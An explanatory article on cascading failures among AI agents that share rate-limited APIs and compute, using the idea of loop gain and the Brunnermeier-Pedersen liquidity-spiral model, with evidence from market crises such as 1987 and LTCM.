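# Cascading failures among AI agents that share limited resources

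## What AI agents share and when a failure cascades

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions over several steps, such as writing and running code or placing trades, with little human direction. Companies and individuals now run groups of agents that use the same processors, online services and markets. Each agent also has limits, such as a quota, a deadline or a budget. A cascading failure begins when one agent reaches its limit and responds sensibly, for example by repeating a request or selling, and that response pushes other agents to their own limits.

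*HiveMind* (Agyemang, Kponyo and colleagues, 2026) describes a small incident with most of the features of a cascading failure. On 15 April 2026, the researchers started 11 copies of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to write scripts that demonstrate security flaws. All 11 reached Anthropic's models through one account key and one network proxy. Three agents failed partway through, two when their connections dropped and one on a server error. Each had used about 45,000 tokens, the word fragments in which providers measure a model's work, and all of that work was lost. The service had enough capacity to handle the 11 agents one after another. The eight that survived had happened to space their requests widely enough, and the researchers estimate that starting the agents five seconds apart would have prevented all three failures.

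None of the 11 did anything wrong. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025) make the general point in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*: "A collection of safe agents does not guarantee a safe collection of agents". In finance, the worst version of this is called systemic risk, the possible collapse of an entire market. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) applies the term to AI agents whose interaction produces effects that nobody could deduce from any one of them.

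Even so, the April incident was not a cascade in the strict sense. An agent that fails stops sending requests, so each failure left more capacity for the agents still running.

### Resources and the limits on them

A shared resource is one with limited capacity that many agents use at once. A hard constraint is a limit that an agent may not exceed. Providers often impose hard constraints to protect a shared resource, but an agent can hit its limit while the resource has spare capacity, or find the resource overloaded while still under its limit. Anthropic's developer reference page *Errors* lists code 429 for a customer that has hit its own limit and code 529 for an overloaded service, which can happen when traffic across all customers is heavy.

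Most of what agents do depends on compute, the processors on which AI models run. Google Cloud sells pay-as-you-go access to its Gemini models from a pool that customers share, and a 429 error there signals temporary contention for the pool, not an exhausted fixed quota. In a 2025 description of such a pool, Google Cloud explained that each customer gets less throughput when more customers are active. The hard constraint on compute is usually time. A job has to finish by a certain hour, or the program that requested a reply times out after a set number of seconds, and a service too slow to meet that limit counts as having failed.

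An API (application programming interface) is the channel through which one program requests work from another. APIs typically have a rate limit, a cap on how many requests or tokens a customer may use in a given time. Anthropic's *Rate limits* currently allows an organisation on the lowest of its three standard tiers to send Claude Fable 5.2 up to 4,000 requests and 500,000 input tokens a minute, and to spend at most $500 a month on the API. A fleet of coding agents is likely to reach the token limit first. If each request carries 50,000 tokens that the service has not already stored, ten requests use up the minute's allowance. Anthropic also has a ramp limit, which can refuse requests after a sharp rise in use even when the customer is below its other caps. It describes all these figures as maximums, with no guaranteed minimum.

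These limits apply to the customer, so all of a customer's agents can be affected by the same limit. OpenAI's *Troubleshooting API rate limits and 429 errors* explains that its limits can apply to a whole organisation or project rather than to individual users. Twenty agents in one company may therefore share one allowance without being able to see how much the others have used. Both companies may also enforce a limit of 60 requests a minute as one request a second, so a burst can fail even when average use is low. Subscription plans for coding agents have their own quotas. Woolf (2026) points out in *What's the deal with all the random weekly quota resets for agents* that a five-hour quota protects the servers by helping to stagger use.

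Agents also depend on services other than models. GitHub, the site where much of the world's software is stored, began a plan in October 2025 to increase its capacity tenfold. By February 2026 the target was thirtyfold. In *An update on GitHub availability* (2026), GitHub named the rapid growth of software development by agents as the main reason. The number of commits (saved changes to code) rose from 1.4 billion to 2.9 billion a month between April and August, according to GitHub's *The August 17 outage, and the work ahead*.

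In a market, the shared resource is the other traders who are willing to buy near the current price. An agent that must sell quickly uses up some of those buyers, so the next seller gets a lower price. Trading agents work under budgets, risk limits that cap how much they may stand to lose, and margin requirements. Margin is the part of a position that a trader must pay for with its own capital. A request quota stays the same whatever other customers do, but a falling price reduces a trader's capital and brings the trader closer to its margin limit even if it does nothing. In both settings, tightening a constraint means reducing the room an agent has left before it hits the limit.

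### Shocks, congestion, crowding and cascades

People use "cascade" loosely for any failure that takes down many systems at once. GitHub's availability report for August 2026 describes that month's five incidents in enough detail to distinguish some of the types of failure (GitHub, 2026).

On 27 August, a fault occurred at an outside company that serves the model Kimi K3 to users of Copilot, GitHub's AI coding assistant. At the peak, more than half of the requests to that model failed, while requests to other models went through. This was a common shock, an event that hits many agents directly and at once, without feedback between them. A lone user of Kimi K3 would have fared as badly as one among thousands. Reid and colleagues describe another common shock, "monoculture collapse", in which agents built on similar models share the same weaknesses and fail on the same inputs. They reserve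 "cascading" for errors that spread from agent to agent and grow on the way. Agents that have never exchanged a message can still exhaust the same quota, so cascades that arise from shared limits don't require communication.

Congestion occurs when demand exceeds capacity, and it ends when demand falls. *Toward Agentic Governance* (2026), a study of when AI agents intervene in public forums, reports a possible accidental case. When more than four copies of the agent software ran at once, rate limits produced an apparent error rate of 82 per cent in part of the experiment. With one or two copies, the rate fell below 2 per cent. The study calls this a rate-limit cascade, but ordinary congestion would also have eased once fewer copies ran.

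Crowding can occur even when total capacity is ample. Suppose two providers are equally good and a hundred agents all pick whichever one answered faster a minute ago. That provider overloads while the other sits idle, and a minute later the agents may all switch. Reducing demand would help, but so would spreading the same demand evenly. The case of the 11 coding agents in April was similar, because they crowded into one moment when a slightly later one was free.

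Research on power grids offers a good model of a cascade in the strict sense. Qi, Ju and Sun (2014), in *Estimating the Propagation of Interdependent Cascading Outages With Multi-Type Branching Processes*, describe large blackouts as sequences of dependent outages that successively weaken the system, so each failure makes the next more likely. GitHub's incident of 6 August had this form. A routine update briefly reduced capacity at one site of GitHub Actions, the service that runs automated jobs such as software tests. Traffic shifted to the remaining sites, which were already running close to their limits, and overloaded them. Most of the damage came from the system's response to the update, not from the update itself. Engineers reversed the update, but they still had to add capacity and hold back incoming work for roughly two hours to stabilise the system, and the incident lasted more than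 ten hours.

Real incidents often mix the types. The outage of 17 August began as congestion when traffic reached a new peak. Faulty software on the users' side then kept repeating failed requests, which added to the load during recovery.

### Three conditions for a cascade

A failure cascades among agents only when they share a resource, constraints bind for many of them at once, and their responses tighten the constraints of others. If any of these conditions is missing, the failure stays local or fades.

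One agent's trouble can spread to another only if they share a resource. Agents with separate account keys still share one if the same processors serve all of them. The second condition is that the agents have little spare capacity. When agents run at a third of their limits, a disturbance uses up some of the spare capacity and none of them has to react. When they run close to their limits, a brief loss of capacity forces many of them to react in the same minute, as happened at GitHub on 6 August. Shared quotas and deadlines make this more likely because they bring agents close to their limits at the same time.

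The April incident lacked the third condition, which concerns how an agent's response to a shortage affects the other agents. Giving up or waiting frees capacity, but repeating the request at once can reduce it. For example, OpenAI counts unsuccessful requests towards the per-minute limit, so an agent that keeps resending can prolong the shortage. *ContinuityBench* (Pandey and Singh, 2026) tested 100 simultaneous conversations that used a backup provider with a strict rate limit. Retries at fixed intervals locked the conversations out of that provider permanently.

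Retries can also help agents survive when they are coordinated. Agyemang and colleagues replayed their incident against a simulated API, using a scheduler that held back requests and repeated failed ones through a single controlled gate. All 11 agents survived, but seven died when the researchers switched off only the retries. The researchers warn against agents retrying independently, because ten agents that receive the same error may all retry at once and hit the limit again. The simulated agents died at their first unrecoverable error, so the high failure rates in these tests measure how fragile the agents are under contention, not a feedback loop.

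### Loop gain

Loop gain, written g, measures the strength of the third condition. It is the amount of further pressure that one unit of pressure causes after one round of responses. The unit can be a failed request or a dollar of forced selling.

Take an API that can serve 1,000 requests a minute and already receives exactly that many. A burst adds 100 requests for one minute, and 100 fail. If agents resend half of the failures in the next minute, 50 requests too many arrive and 50 fail, then 25, and so on. Here g is 0.5. For an initial shock of one unit, the total is

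T = 1 + g + g² + g³ + …

Multiplying both sides by g gives gT = g + g² + g³ + …, which is the same series without its first term. Subtracting the second line from the first leaves T − gT = 1, and so

T = 1/(1 − g).

For positive g, the step is valid only when g is below 1, because the later rounds then shrink towards zero and the total is finite. With g at 0.5 the total is 2, so the burst causes 200 failures in total. With g at 0.9 the total is 10, and the same burst causes 1,000. If agents resend every failed request once a minute, g is exactly 1 and the excess of 100 returns every minute indefinitely. When g is above 1, each round is larger than the last until something outside the loop stops the growth, such as an operator who blocks traffic or a buyer with fresh money, or until the agents have nothing left to resend or sell.

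Responses that relieve pressure have a negative g. If each failure leads agents to withdraw half a request's worth of demand, g is −0.5 and the total effect is two thirds of the original shock. The April agents had a negative g because they fell silent when they failed.

The formula gives the final size of the damage but not how fast it builds. At a g of 0.9, ten rounds of pressure, counting the shock itself, add up to 6.5 of the eventual 10 units. An operator has some time to step in if each round takes a minute, but only an automatic rule will act soon enough if a round takes a few milliseconds, as it can in automated trading. The formula's weakest assumption is that g is fixed. In practice g depends on how much slack remains, so in the same system it may be close to zero on a quiet morning and above 1 at the afternoon peak. A large shock can itself raise g by using up the slack.

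Researchers studying power grids and financial markets have arrived at the same quantity. Qi and colleagues use the average number of further outages that each power outage produces, and a cascade dies out when that average is below 1. *Quantifying reflexivity in financial markets* (Filimonov and Sornette, 2012) defines a "branching ratio" as the average number of price changes that one price change directly triggers, and derives the same sum. Both numbers are averages over chance events, so even when the average is above 1, a single disturbance may die out, though it has some probability of continuing to grow.

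Filimonov and Sornette also tried to measure it by fitting their model to some 24 million price changes, between 1998 and 2010, in a heavily traded contract on the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. Outside news accounted for about 70 per cent of the changes in 1998 and for less than 30 per cent from 2007 onwards. If the remaining share is read as loop gain, it rose from about 0.3 to more than 0.7, which raises the multiplier from 1.4 to at least 3.3. But *Critical reflexivity in financial markets* (2013) found that a model with a ratio of exactly 1 fitted its data well, and *Hawkes processes in finance* (2015), a review of such models, cites a finding that the ratio had stayed very close to 1 throughout the decade. According to the review, how best to estimate the ratio is still debated.

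That dispute matters more than the gap between 0.7 and 1 might suggest, because amplification rises steeply as g approaches 1. A g of 0.90 multiplies a shock by 10, 0.95 by 20 and 0.99 by 100, so an estimate that is off by a few hundredths can miss most of the danger. The market figures also include every kind of feedback, such as traders copying one another or splitting large orders into small ones, so they can't be used as estimates of the loop gain from hard constraints alone.

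Because g is a ratio without units, it can describe a loop of margin calls, a loop of repeated requests, or the two combined. Qi and colleagues tracked several kinds of outage together in a simulated power grid and found the system closer to the critical point once they counted how each kind set off the others. Suppose, for illustration, that pressure on an API and pressure in a market each have a loop gain of 0.5, so that either alone would double a shock. Suppose also that each unit of pressure on one side causes 0.4 units on the other. This might happen if trading agents that cannot get a model's answer in time close their positions, and falling prices prompt a rush of new requests. Each unit of pressure then produces 0.9 units in the next round, and with a combined gain of 0.9, a shock grows tenfold instead of doubling.

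## How a liquidity spiral works

In a market, loop gain depends largely on how traders borrow. A liquidity spiral is a loop in which falling prices tighten traders' funding, which forces sales that lower prices further. *Market Liquidity and Funding Liquidity* (Brunnermeier and Pedersen, 2009) presents a much-cited model of it. The model is simple enough that a reader can calculate by hand how much further selling a given loss will cause and at what point the process runs away.

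### Customers, speculators and financiers

The model begins with customers, who are investors that need to buy or sell. Some learn they will soon receive more shares than they want to hold, and others that they will be short by the same number. If they all came to market on the same day, they would trade with one another at the asset's fundamental value, the payoff a fully informed person would expect from it. But sometimes they come at different times, with the sellers in the market today and the buyer arriving tomorrow.

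Speculators (dealers, hedge funds and banks) fill the gap by buying from the sellers today and selling to the buyer tomorrow, when the price returns to fundamental value. Their expected profit is the discount at which they buy. They know the fundamental value and are indifferent to risk, so with unlimited money they would buy everything on offer at the slightest discount, and the discount would disappear.

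However, speculators have to borrow from financiers, the banks and brokers that lend against securities, and no financier lends the full price. In slides that accompany the paper, Brunnermeier and Pedersen give the example of a $100 share against which a financier lends $90. The speculator has to put up the other $10, which is called the margin. A speculator that bets on a fall in the price also needs a margin. It borrows a share and sells it for $100, but has to leave $110 with the lender as security, so its margin is also $10.

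In the model, the total margin on a speculator's positions cannot exceed its capital. With $1,000 of capital and a margin of $10 a share, a speculator can hold 100 shares worth $10,000. If the margin doubles to $20, the speculator can hold only 50 shares, even though it has lost nothing.

The word "liquidity" has two meanings here. Market liquidity is the ease of trading an asset, and the model measures the lack of it by the gap between the price and the fundamental value. Funding liquidity is the ease with which traders obtain money. The model measures its scarcity by the profit that speculators could make with one more dollar of capital. A short equation connects the two:

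discount = margin × profit on an extra dollar of capital

Suppose the margin on an asset is $30 and an extra dollar of capital would earn 10 cents. Speculators put their money wherever it earns the most per dollar of margin, so the asset must trade $3 below its fundamental value, which is 10 cents for each dollar of margin. When capital is plentiful, an extra dollar earns nothing and the price equals the fundamental value.

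A change in American rules allowed a fairly clean test of this connection. From July 2005, regulators let brokers set the margin on options on a whole market index according to the risk of the customer's entire portfolio. Options on single companies kept the old rules for another year. For one common combination of index options, the required margin fell from $19,149 to $6,704. *Does Funding Liquidity Cause Market Liquidity?* (Jylhä, 2019) compares the two groups of options before and after the change. Trading in index options grew by 16 per cent more than trading in the others, and the gap between buying and selling prices narrowed by about 9 per cent. It narrowed most for the options whose margins fell most. Markets were calm and the exchanges had applied for the change three years earlier, so the change was probably not a reaction to market conditions. The study shows that easier funding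 makes markets more liquid, but a spiral also needs falling prices to make funding harder, which the study does not test.

### Why margins rise when prices fall

Financiers worry that a speculator will default and that the security will fall in price before they can sell it. The margin is meant to absorb that fall. In the model, financiers set the margin by value-at-risk, which means they choose one large enough that the price has only a small chance, say 1 per cent, of moving against the speculator by more than the margin before the next date. If price changes are normally distributed, the 1 per cent margin is 2.33 times the volatility, the standard deviation of the next price change.

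Large changes tend to follow large changes. The model represents this with a simple rule for the volatility of the fundamental value:

next period's volatility = σ + θ|Δv|

Here Δv is the latest change in fundamental value, σ is the volatility after a period without news, and θ is the volatility that each dollar of change adds.

Many financiers cannot observe Δv. They see only the change in price, Δp. If they think it unlikely that sellers have arrived ahead of buyers, they will treat nearly all of the price change as news about the asset, and the margin on a share becomes

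m = σ̄ + θ̄|Δp|

where σ̄ and θ̄ are σ and θ multiplied by 2.33. A wave of forced selling that lowers the price will now raise the margin, even if nothing about the asset has changed. Brunnermeier and Pedersen call such margins destabilizing.

The margin formula depends on the size of the total price swing, so forced selling raises the margin only if it makes the swing larger, as it does when bad news and heavy selling coincide. If good news raises the price by $10 and forced selling lowers it by $6, the financier sees a swing of only $4 and asks for less margin than it would have without the selling.

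A financier who knows the fundamental value behaves quite differently. Its margin on a share that a speculator buys is

m = σ̄ + θ̄|Δv| − (v − p)

so each dollar of discount takes a dollar off the margin. Someone who pays $110 for a share worth $120, and expects to sell it at its full value tomorrow, has a cushion of $10 against bad news. Lending to that person is safer than lending to someone who paid $120. Such margins are stabilizing, because speculators can borrow more easily just when the market needs them to buy.

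Brunnermeier and Pedersen acknowledge that stabilizing margins are hard to avoid in theory, but in actual crises margins have often gone up. In practice, lenders mostly estimate risk from past price movements, which is close to what the uninformed financier does. The working paper that preceded the article, *Market Liquidity and Funding Liquidity* (Brunnermeier and Pedersen, 2005), adds that the cushion exists only if the financier knows both the share's value and that the price will recover before the loan comes due. A financier who is sure that a share is too cheap, but does not know when buyers will appear, keeps the margin constant.

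### From a lost dollar to a falling price

Suppose that customers are selling, that speculators have used all their capital to buy, and that the speculators then lose a dollar on some unrelated business. The price falls by

1 / [(2/γσ²)m + (∂m/∂p)x₁ − x₀]

In this formula, m is the margin per share, γ measures how much the customers dislike risk, and σ is the volatility they expect over the next period. The speculators held x₀ shares before the selling began and now hold x₁. The term ∂m/∂p is the change in the margin when the price rises by a dollar. It is negative if margins rise as prices fall.

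The first term in the brackets covers the simplest case, in which margins are fixed and speculators start with no shares. A speculator who loses a dollar has to give up 1/m shares. The only other people in the market, the two customers who wanted to sell, must hold those shares instead. Each is willing to keep 1/γσ² more shares for every dollar that the price drops below fundamental value, so together they keep 2/γσ². The price therefore falls by γσ²/2m and does not fall further.

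The second term produces the margin spiral. When financiers are uninformed, a lower price raises the margin on each of the x₁ shares. Speculators no longer have enough capital to hold all of them and must sell some, which lowers the price again.

The third term produces the loss spiral, which can occur even when margins stay constant if speculators already hold shares. If the price falls by one dollar, the speculator with $1,000 of capital and 100 shares at a margin of $10 per share loses $100. The remaining $900 supports only 90 shares, so the speculator has to sell ten. If x₀ is negative because speculators had bet on a fall, they gain as the price drops and can buy more, which slows the fall.

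The formula is easier to understand as a comparison of two amounts of money. When the price drops by a dollar, customers keep more of their shares and speculators need to carry fewer, which frees some capital. Call this amount k; it equals (2/γσ²)m. The same drop also uses up capital through higher margins and through losses on old positions. Call this amount l; it equals −(∂m/∂p)x₁ + x₀. The price response is then 1/(k − l), and as long as l is smaller in size than k, it can also be written as a series:

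1/(k − l) = 1/k + l/k² + l²/k³ + …

The first entry is the direct effect of the lost dollar. Each later entry is the effect of one more trip around the loop, in which a lower price tightens funding and tighter funding leads to further sales. Each of these later entries is l/k times the one before, so l/k is the loop gain g, and the multiplier 1/(1 − g) applies.

The margin spiral and the loss spiral both add to l, so their loop gains add up, and their combined effect is larger than the sum of their separate effects. If each has a loop gain of 0.4, either one alone multiplies the direct effect by 1.67, which adds 67 per cent. Together they have a gain of 0.8, which multiplies the direct effect by 5 and so adds 400 per cent, compared with 133 per cent for the sum of the two separate effects. The difference comes from sequences that need both spirals. For example, losses force a sale, the lower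 price raises margins, the higher margins force another sale, and that sale causes new losses.

### A worked example

Brunnermeier and Pedersen illustrate the model with a share that initially cost $130. Its fundamental value has just fallen to $120. The volatility parameters are σ = 10 and θ = 0.3, and the customers' risk aversion is γ = 0.05. Customers want to sell 30 shares at the fundamental value. The speculators own no shares and have $900 in cash. The financiers are uninformed, set margins to cover all but 1 per cent of outcomes, and believe there is a 1 per cent chance that customers have arrived separately.

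The market has two stable prices. At $120, the speculators buy all 30 shares and there is no discount. At about $94, the market is badly illiquid, but nobody has a reason or the means to raise the price. If the speculators lose $150 before they trade, only an illiquid price remains possible.

The simplified margin formula, m = 2.33 × (10 + 0.3|Δp|), shows what goes wrong between these prices. The following table applies it to the paper's numbers, but the resulting figures are not in the paper.

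| Price | Margin per share | Shares customers sell | Capital needed to buy them | Shares that $750 pays for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $120 | $30.2 | 30.0 | $907 | 24.8 |
| $110 | $37.2 | 27.6 | $1,028 | 20.2 |
| $100 | $44.2 | 25.3 | $1,117 | 17.0 |

In most markets, a lower price ends a shortage of buyers. Here, customers sell fewer shares as the price drops, but the margin rises faster than the number of shares falls, so the capital needed increases. The capital shortage grows from $157 at a price of $120 to $367 at a price of $100.

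The paper does not give a loop gain for this example, but the same figures yield one. After the loss of $150, the speculators can carry 24.8 shares at $120. If the price drops by a dollar, the margin rises by 70 cents a share, which takes up about $17.30 of capital. Customers keep 0.24 more shares, which frees only $7.20. The loop gain is 17.3 divided by 7.2, or about 2.4. Each dollar of decline requires a further decline of $2.40, so the price jumps because it can't settle anywhere near $120.

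With the full $900, the loop gain at $120 would be even higher, about 2.9, because the speculators would be paying the higher margin on 30 shares. But their capital just covers the 30 shares, so the loop doesn't start. The market therefore appears healthy, with the price equal to fundamental value, even though a small loss would make it collapse. Anyone measuring how the price reacts to small changes in capital would see no reaction until the constraint binds.

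The price stops falling when financiers relax the margin. They assume a moderate drop most likely reflects news, but a drop below about $100 is so large that they begin to suspect a temporary shortage of buyers and expect the price to rebound. At $94 customers sell about 24 shares, so the speculators' $900 must be covering a margin of roughly $38 a share, whereas the simplified formula would require $48. Because that formula ignores the relaxed margin, it would take the price down to about $36. It is also slightly too strict at $120, where it requires $907 and the speculators have $900. The formula explains the direction and severity of the move, but the two stable prices come from the paper's fuller calculation.

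Much of the fall in price would have happened without the spiral. If margins had stayed fixed at $30.2, the $150 loss would still have brought the price down to about $98, at a steady 14 cents for each dollar lost. With informed financiers, who relax the margin as soon as a discount appears, the price would have stopped at about $116. Rising margins turn what would have been a gradual decline into a sudden one, and they make a price of $94 possible even when the speculators have lost nothing.

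### Fragility

Brunnermeier and Pedersen call a market fragile when an arbitrarily small change in the speculators' capital or in the fundamental value can make the price jump. They prove that this must happen somewhere if, over some range of prices, a lower price increases the capital that speculators need. With a lot of capital, the only possible price is the fundamental value, and with very little, it is an illiquid price. In between, both are possible, and the model does not determine which will occur. But as capital shrinks, the price must at some point jump from the fundamental value to the illiquid price.

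A market can become fragile when speculators already own a large stock of shares or when margins react strongly to price swings. The large stock works through the loss spiral and can make the market fragile even when informed financiers set stabilizing margins. Margins react strongly only when θ is high and financiers are uninformed and believe that customers rarely arrive separately. Financiers who have seldom seen a temporary shortage of buyers are therefore most likely to mistake one for news and make it worse.

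Bad news about the asset, a rise in volatility or a few more shares for sale can push the market past the same threshold as a loss. A small increase in the number of shares customers want to sell can therefore lead speculators to buy far fewer.

The model predicts that borrowing will have opposite effects in good and bad times. When speculators are far from their limits, borrowing lets them buy from impatient sellers, which keeps prices steady. Once they reach their limits, the same loans force them to sell. *Trader Leverage and Liquidity* (Kahraman and Tookes, 2017) tests this on the Indian stock market, where investors may buy a share with borrowed money only if a standard order of 100,000 rupees, about $2,000, moves its price by less than 1 per cent. The regulator revises the list of eligible shares each month. Shares just above and just below the threshold are nearly alike except for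 the right to borrow, so a jump in liquidity at the threshold is probably due to borrowing.

On average, eligible shares were more liquid, and investors who borrowed tended to buy when prices fell and sell when they rose, as the speculators in the model do. Both results reversed during severe market downturns, when eligible shares lost more liquidity than the others and borrowers sold as the market fell. Few other studies separate forced selling so well from the panic that usually accompanies it. However, the comparison cannot show how many rounds of the spiral took place or how large the loop gain was.

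### How illiquidity spreads to other assets

Speculators usually trade many assets and pay all the margins out of one pool of capital. They buy wherever the discount is largest relative to the margin, which equalises that ratio across everything they hold. When they lose money in one market, the profit on an extra dollar of capital rises, and so does the discount on every asset they hold.

Suppose that one share has a margin of $20 and a riskier one has a margin of $40. If an extra dollar of capital earns 10 cents, the discounts are $2 and $4. If a loss in another market then makes capital scarcer, so that an extra dollar earns 30 cents, the discounts grow to $6 and $12. The riskier share has fallen by $8 and the safer one by $4, although neither company has had any news. Traders call this pattern a flight to quality.

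If the price of one asset jumps, so do the others. Speculators will not keep one market perfectly liquid while another offers a large discount, because they would earn more by moving their money to the second. Brunnermeier and Pedersen extend their example to two assets and find that both have a second, illiquid price over the same range of losses. Their general proof holds only if margins react weakly to price swings, but the margin spiral causes fragility only if they react strongly. When margins react strongly, the claim that prices jump together is therefore supported only by the two-asset example.

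*Systematic Liquidity and Leverage* (Kahraman and Tookes, 2017) also uses the Indian rules, to test the prediction that shares investors can buy with borrowed money become illiquid at the same time. Eligibility for such borrowing made a significant difference only in severe downturns, when borrowing explained about a third of the increase in shared illiquidity. The data also include the investor and the broker behind each loan. Pairs of shares moved together more in a crisis if the same investors held them on credit, and the effect was larger still if the same brokers had financed them. In the model, the shared pool of capital belongs to the traders and lenders have as much money as they need, but in India the lender seems to have been the more important shared resource.

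Other evidence is less favourable. Karolyi, Lee and Van Dijk (2012), cited by Kahraman and Tookes, found that indirect measures of tight funding, such as local interest rates, had little connection with shared illiquidity in bad times. Foreign investment flows and similar tastes among investors explained more. Interest rates are a crude measure of whether a particular trader can meet its margin, so the Indian result is stronger evidence for this mechanism, though it still leaves roughly two thirds of the increase to other causes.

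### Safety buffers

In the model, speculators who know about spirals keep some capital in reserve even when no constraint binds, because a dollar is worth more to them in a crisis, when discounts are large, than on an ordinary day. An asset that will lose value in a crisis is unattractive to a trader who will need money then, so its price today is below the average of its possible prices tomorrow.

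A small calculation gives an idea of the size of the effect. Suppose that a share will be at $130 tomorrow if markets are calm and at $100 if there is a crisis, and that the two are equally likely. The average is $115. Suppose also that a dollar of capital will be worth $1 in calm markets and $1.70 in the crisis, because it can buy discounted assets. The speculator weights each price by the value of a dollar at that moment and will pay

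(130 × 1 + 100 × 1.70) / (1 + 1.70) = $111

The $4 below the average compensates for the risk of being short of money at the wrong time. If the share's fundamental value is $130 in both cases, the other $15 of the discount reflects the expected cost of the crisis. Both parts of the discount appear while the speculators still have money to spare.

Holding a buffer leaves speculators with less capital to buy shares from today's sellers. The buffers are also likely to be too small for the market as a whole, because each speculator in the model takes prices as given. It will hold enough to protect itself, but it has no reason to consider that its own forced sales will raise other speculators' margins. If speculators could leave debts unpaid without harming their reputation or other business, they would trade up to their limit from the start instead of holding a buffer.

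Even with buffers, the spiral enlarges speculators' losses, but nothing similar enlarges their gains when prices recover. One would therefore expect a trader exposed to a spiral that hasn't happened yet to have a long record of small, steady profits.

### What the result depends on

The most important assumption is that new money arrives slowly. At a price of $94, speculators in the example can earn $26 on a margin of about $38, a return of nearly 70 per cent by the next trading date. Outside investors who understood this would supply capital, and a few hundred dollars would end the crisis. The model holds only if they can't supply it in time. Brunnermeier and Pedersen point out that speculators could raise unlimited new capital at the next date without changing the result, because the missing buyer has arrived by then. The damage from a spiral therefore depends on how long outside money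 takes to arrive relative to how long the shortage of buyers lasts.

The model also assumes that all the rounds of selling happen, in effect, at a single date. It solves for the equilibrium prices, and the separate rounds are a way to interpret the algebra. Like the loop-gain formula, it therefore doesn't show how fast the price falls.

The model also has no buyer who both knows the fundamental value and has money to spare. Speculators know it but run out of capital, and the customers who know it are trying to sell. Novotny (2026), in *Herding and Liquidity in Order-Book Markets. II*, simulated a market that has such buyers. Some traders continually post offers to buy and sell around the fundamental value and face no funding limit. Others hold shares on borrowed money and have to sell when their margins run short. Novotny added a burst of sell orders, during which the market had no buyers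 or no sellers 70 to 88 per cent of the time. Afterwards the figure fell to about 4 per cent and the price returned exactly to its fundamental value. The forced sellers could always sell near a fair price, and no spiral developed.

Novotny then made a single change, having the traders who posted offers gradually switch from the fundamental value to the latest market price as their guide. With no tie to the fundamental value left, the trouble persisted after the burst ended. Forced selling now left the market one-sided about 30 per cent of the time, compared with 10 per cent for an equal volume of ordinary selling. The spiral occurs in this simulation, but only when nobody with money holds to an independent view of what the asset is worth.

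In the same study, Novotny found that trouble did not spread from one market to another. When one market was in distress, traders with tight funding pulled out of a calm one, and the number of active traders there fell from 10 to about 6.5, but that market stayed stable. When Novotny weakened its tie to fundamental value, it became unstable to the same degree whether or not the other market was in distress. This is evidence against the idea that any withdrawal by shared traders will spread a crisis. It is weaker evidence against Brunnermeier and Pedersen's account, in which speculators finance positions in several assets from one pool of capital, so a fall in any asset reduces what they can hold in the others. Novotny did not model traders with borrowed positions in both markets at once, and names this as one case where trouble might still spread.

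## What past market crises show about spirals

A sharp fall in prices does not by itself show that a spiral took place. If share prices fall by a fifth in one day, the cause may be bad news, forced selling, or bad news that set off forced selling. Researchers therefore look at whether prices recover. News about an asset's value should change its price permanently, whereas a price pushed down by forced selling should recover once the selling ends and new buyers arrive. Researchers can also compare similar assets that traders hold on credit to different degrees, as Kahraman and Tookes did with Indian shares. The most direct evidence comes from the records of individual accounts, which show who sold and what limits they faced.

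A price recovery suggests that selling pressure had pushed the price down, but does not show that one trader's sales forced the next to sell. Most evidence from past crises is better at ruling out news as the cause than at ruling out a common shock that made many funds sell at once.

### Were the sales of October 1987 large enough?

In 1987, many American institutions used portfolio insurance, a strategy that limits losses by selling stock-index futures as the market falls. These futures are contracts whose value follows an index of shares. The sales can push prices down further, which triggers more sales. On 19 October, American share prices fell by about 20 per cent. Funding also tightened that month, when the margin on one S&P 500 futures contract rose from $5,000 to $15,000, according to Brunnermeier and Pedersen.

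Defenders of portfolio insurance thought the sales were far too small to have caused the crash. Hayne Leland and Mark Rubinstein, the academics most closely associated with the strategy, calculated that insurers had sold only 0.2 per cent of shares that day (quoted in Kyle and Obizhaeva, 2012, *Large Bets and Stock Market Crashes*). Earlier studies had usually found that selling 1 per cent of a company's shares lowers the price by at most 1 per cent, so these sales should hardly have mattered. Some economists concluded that news must have caused the crash, though it is hard to find any news that was bad enough.

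Kyle and Obizhaeva argue that the earlier studies mislead when applied to a market as active as index futures. They propose that all markets work alike but busier ones run faster. If index futures run 225 times as fast as trading in a typical share, selling 5 per cent of one day's volume in futures is like selling 5 per cent of the daily volume in that share for 225 days in a row. They took estimates of price impact from about 400,000 trades in individual shares between 2001 and 2005 and extrapolated them to five crashes.

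| Episode | Sales as a share of an average day's trading | Predicted fall | Actual fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crash of 1929 | 265% | 46.4% | 25% |
| Crash of October 1987 | 67% | 16.8% | 32% |
| George Soros's sales, three days later | 2.3% | 6.3% | 22% |
| Société Générale, January 2008 | 28% | 10.8% | 9.4% |
| Flash crash, 6 May 2010 | 1.5% | 0.6% | 5.1% |

The actual fall in 1987 was 1.9 times the predicted one. If feedback caused the whole difference, the loop gain would be about 0.5. But portfolio insurers sold because prices were falling, so the recorded sales, and the prediction based on them, already include later rounds of the loop. Breakdowns in the trading system, which a presidential inquiry documented, may also have caused some of the excess. The calculation makes it plausible that the sales did serious damage, but it cannot measure the spiral. It also depends heavily on the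 extrapolation, since the conventional rule predicts a fall of only 0.6 per cent.

Two of the other crashes suggest that heavy selling doesn't always cause a spiral. In January 2008, the French bank Société Générale sold off a huge position that a rogue trader had built. The market fell about as far as the sales alone would predict, so a spiral seems to have added little. In 1929, brokers forced customers to sell shares they had bought on credit, yet prices fell only about half as far as predicted. Kyle and Obizhaeva suggest this was because the financial industry spread the forced sales over several weeks, and because many investors had expected them and kept money ready to buy.

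Nobody had prepared in this way in 1987. Market participants had discussed whether portfolio insurance could cause a meltdown and dismissed the idea. On 20 October, the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, announced that it was ready to supply cash to the financial system, which helped to calm the market.

### Long-Term Capital Management

The collapse of the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management (LTCM) is perhaps the best-known liquidity spiral. LTCM borrowed heavily to bet that gaps between the prices of similar bonds would close. On 17 August 1998, Russia defaulted on its government bonds, investors moved into safer bonds, and the gaps widened. *What Happened To The Quants In August 2007?* (Khandani and Lo, 2007) describes the loss spiral that followed, in which margin calls forced the fund to sell bonds that were hard to trade. In September, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York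 brought together a group of banks, which put about $3.6 billion into the fund and took control of it.

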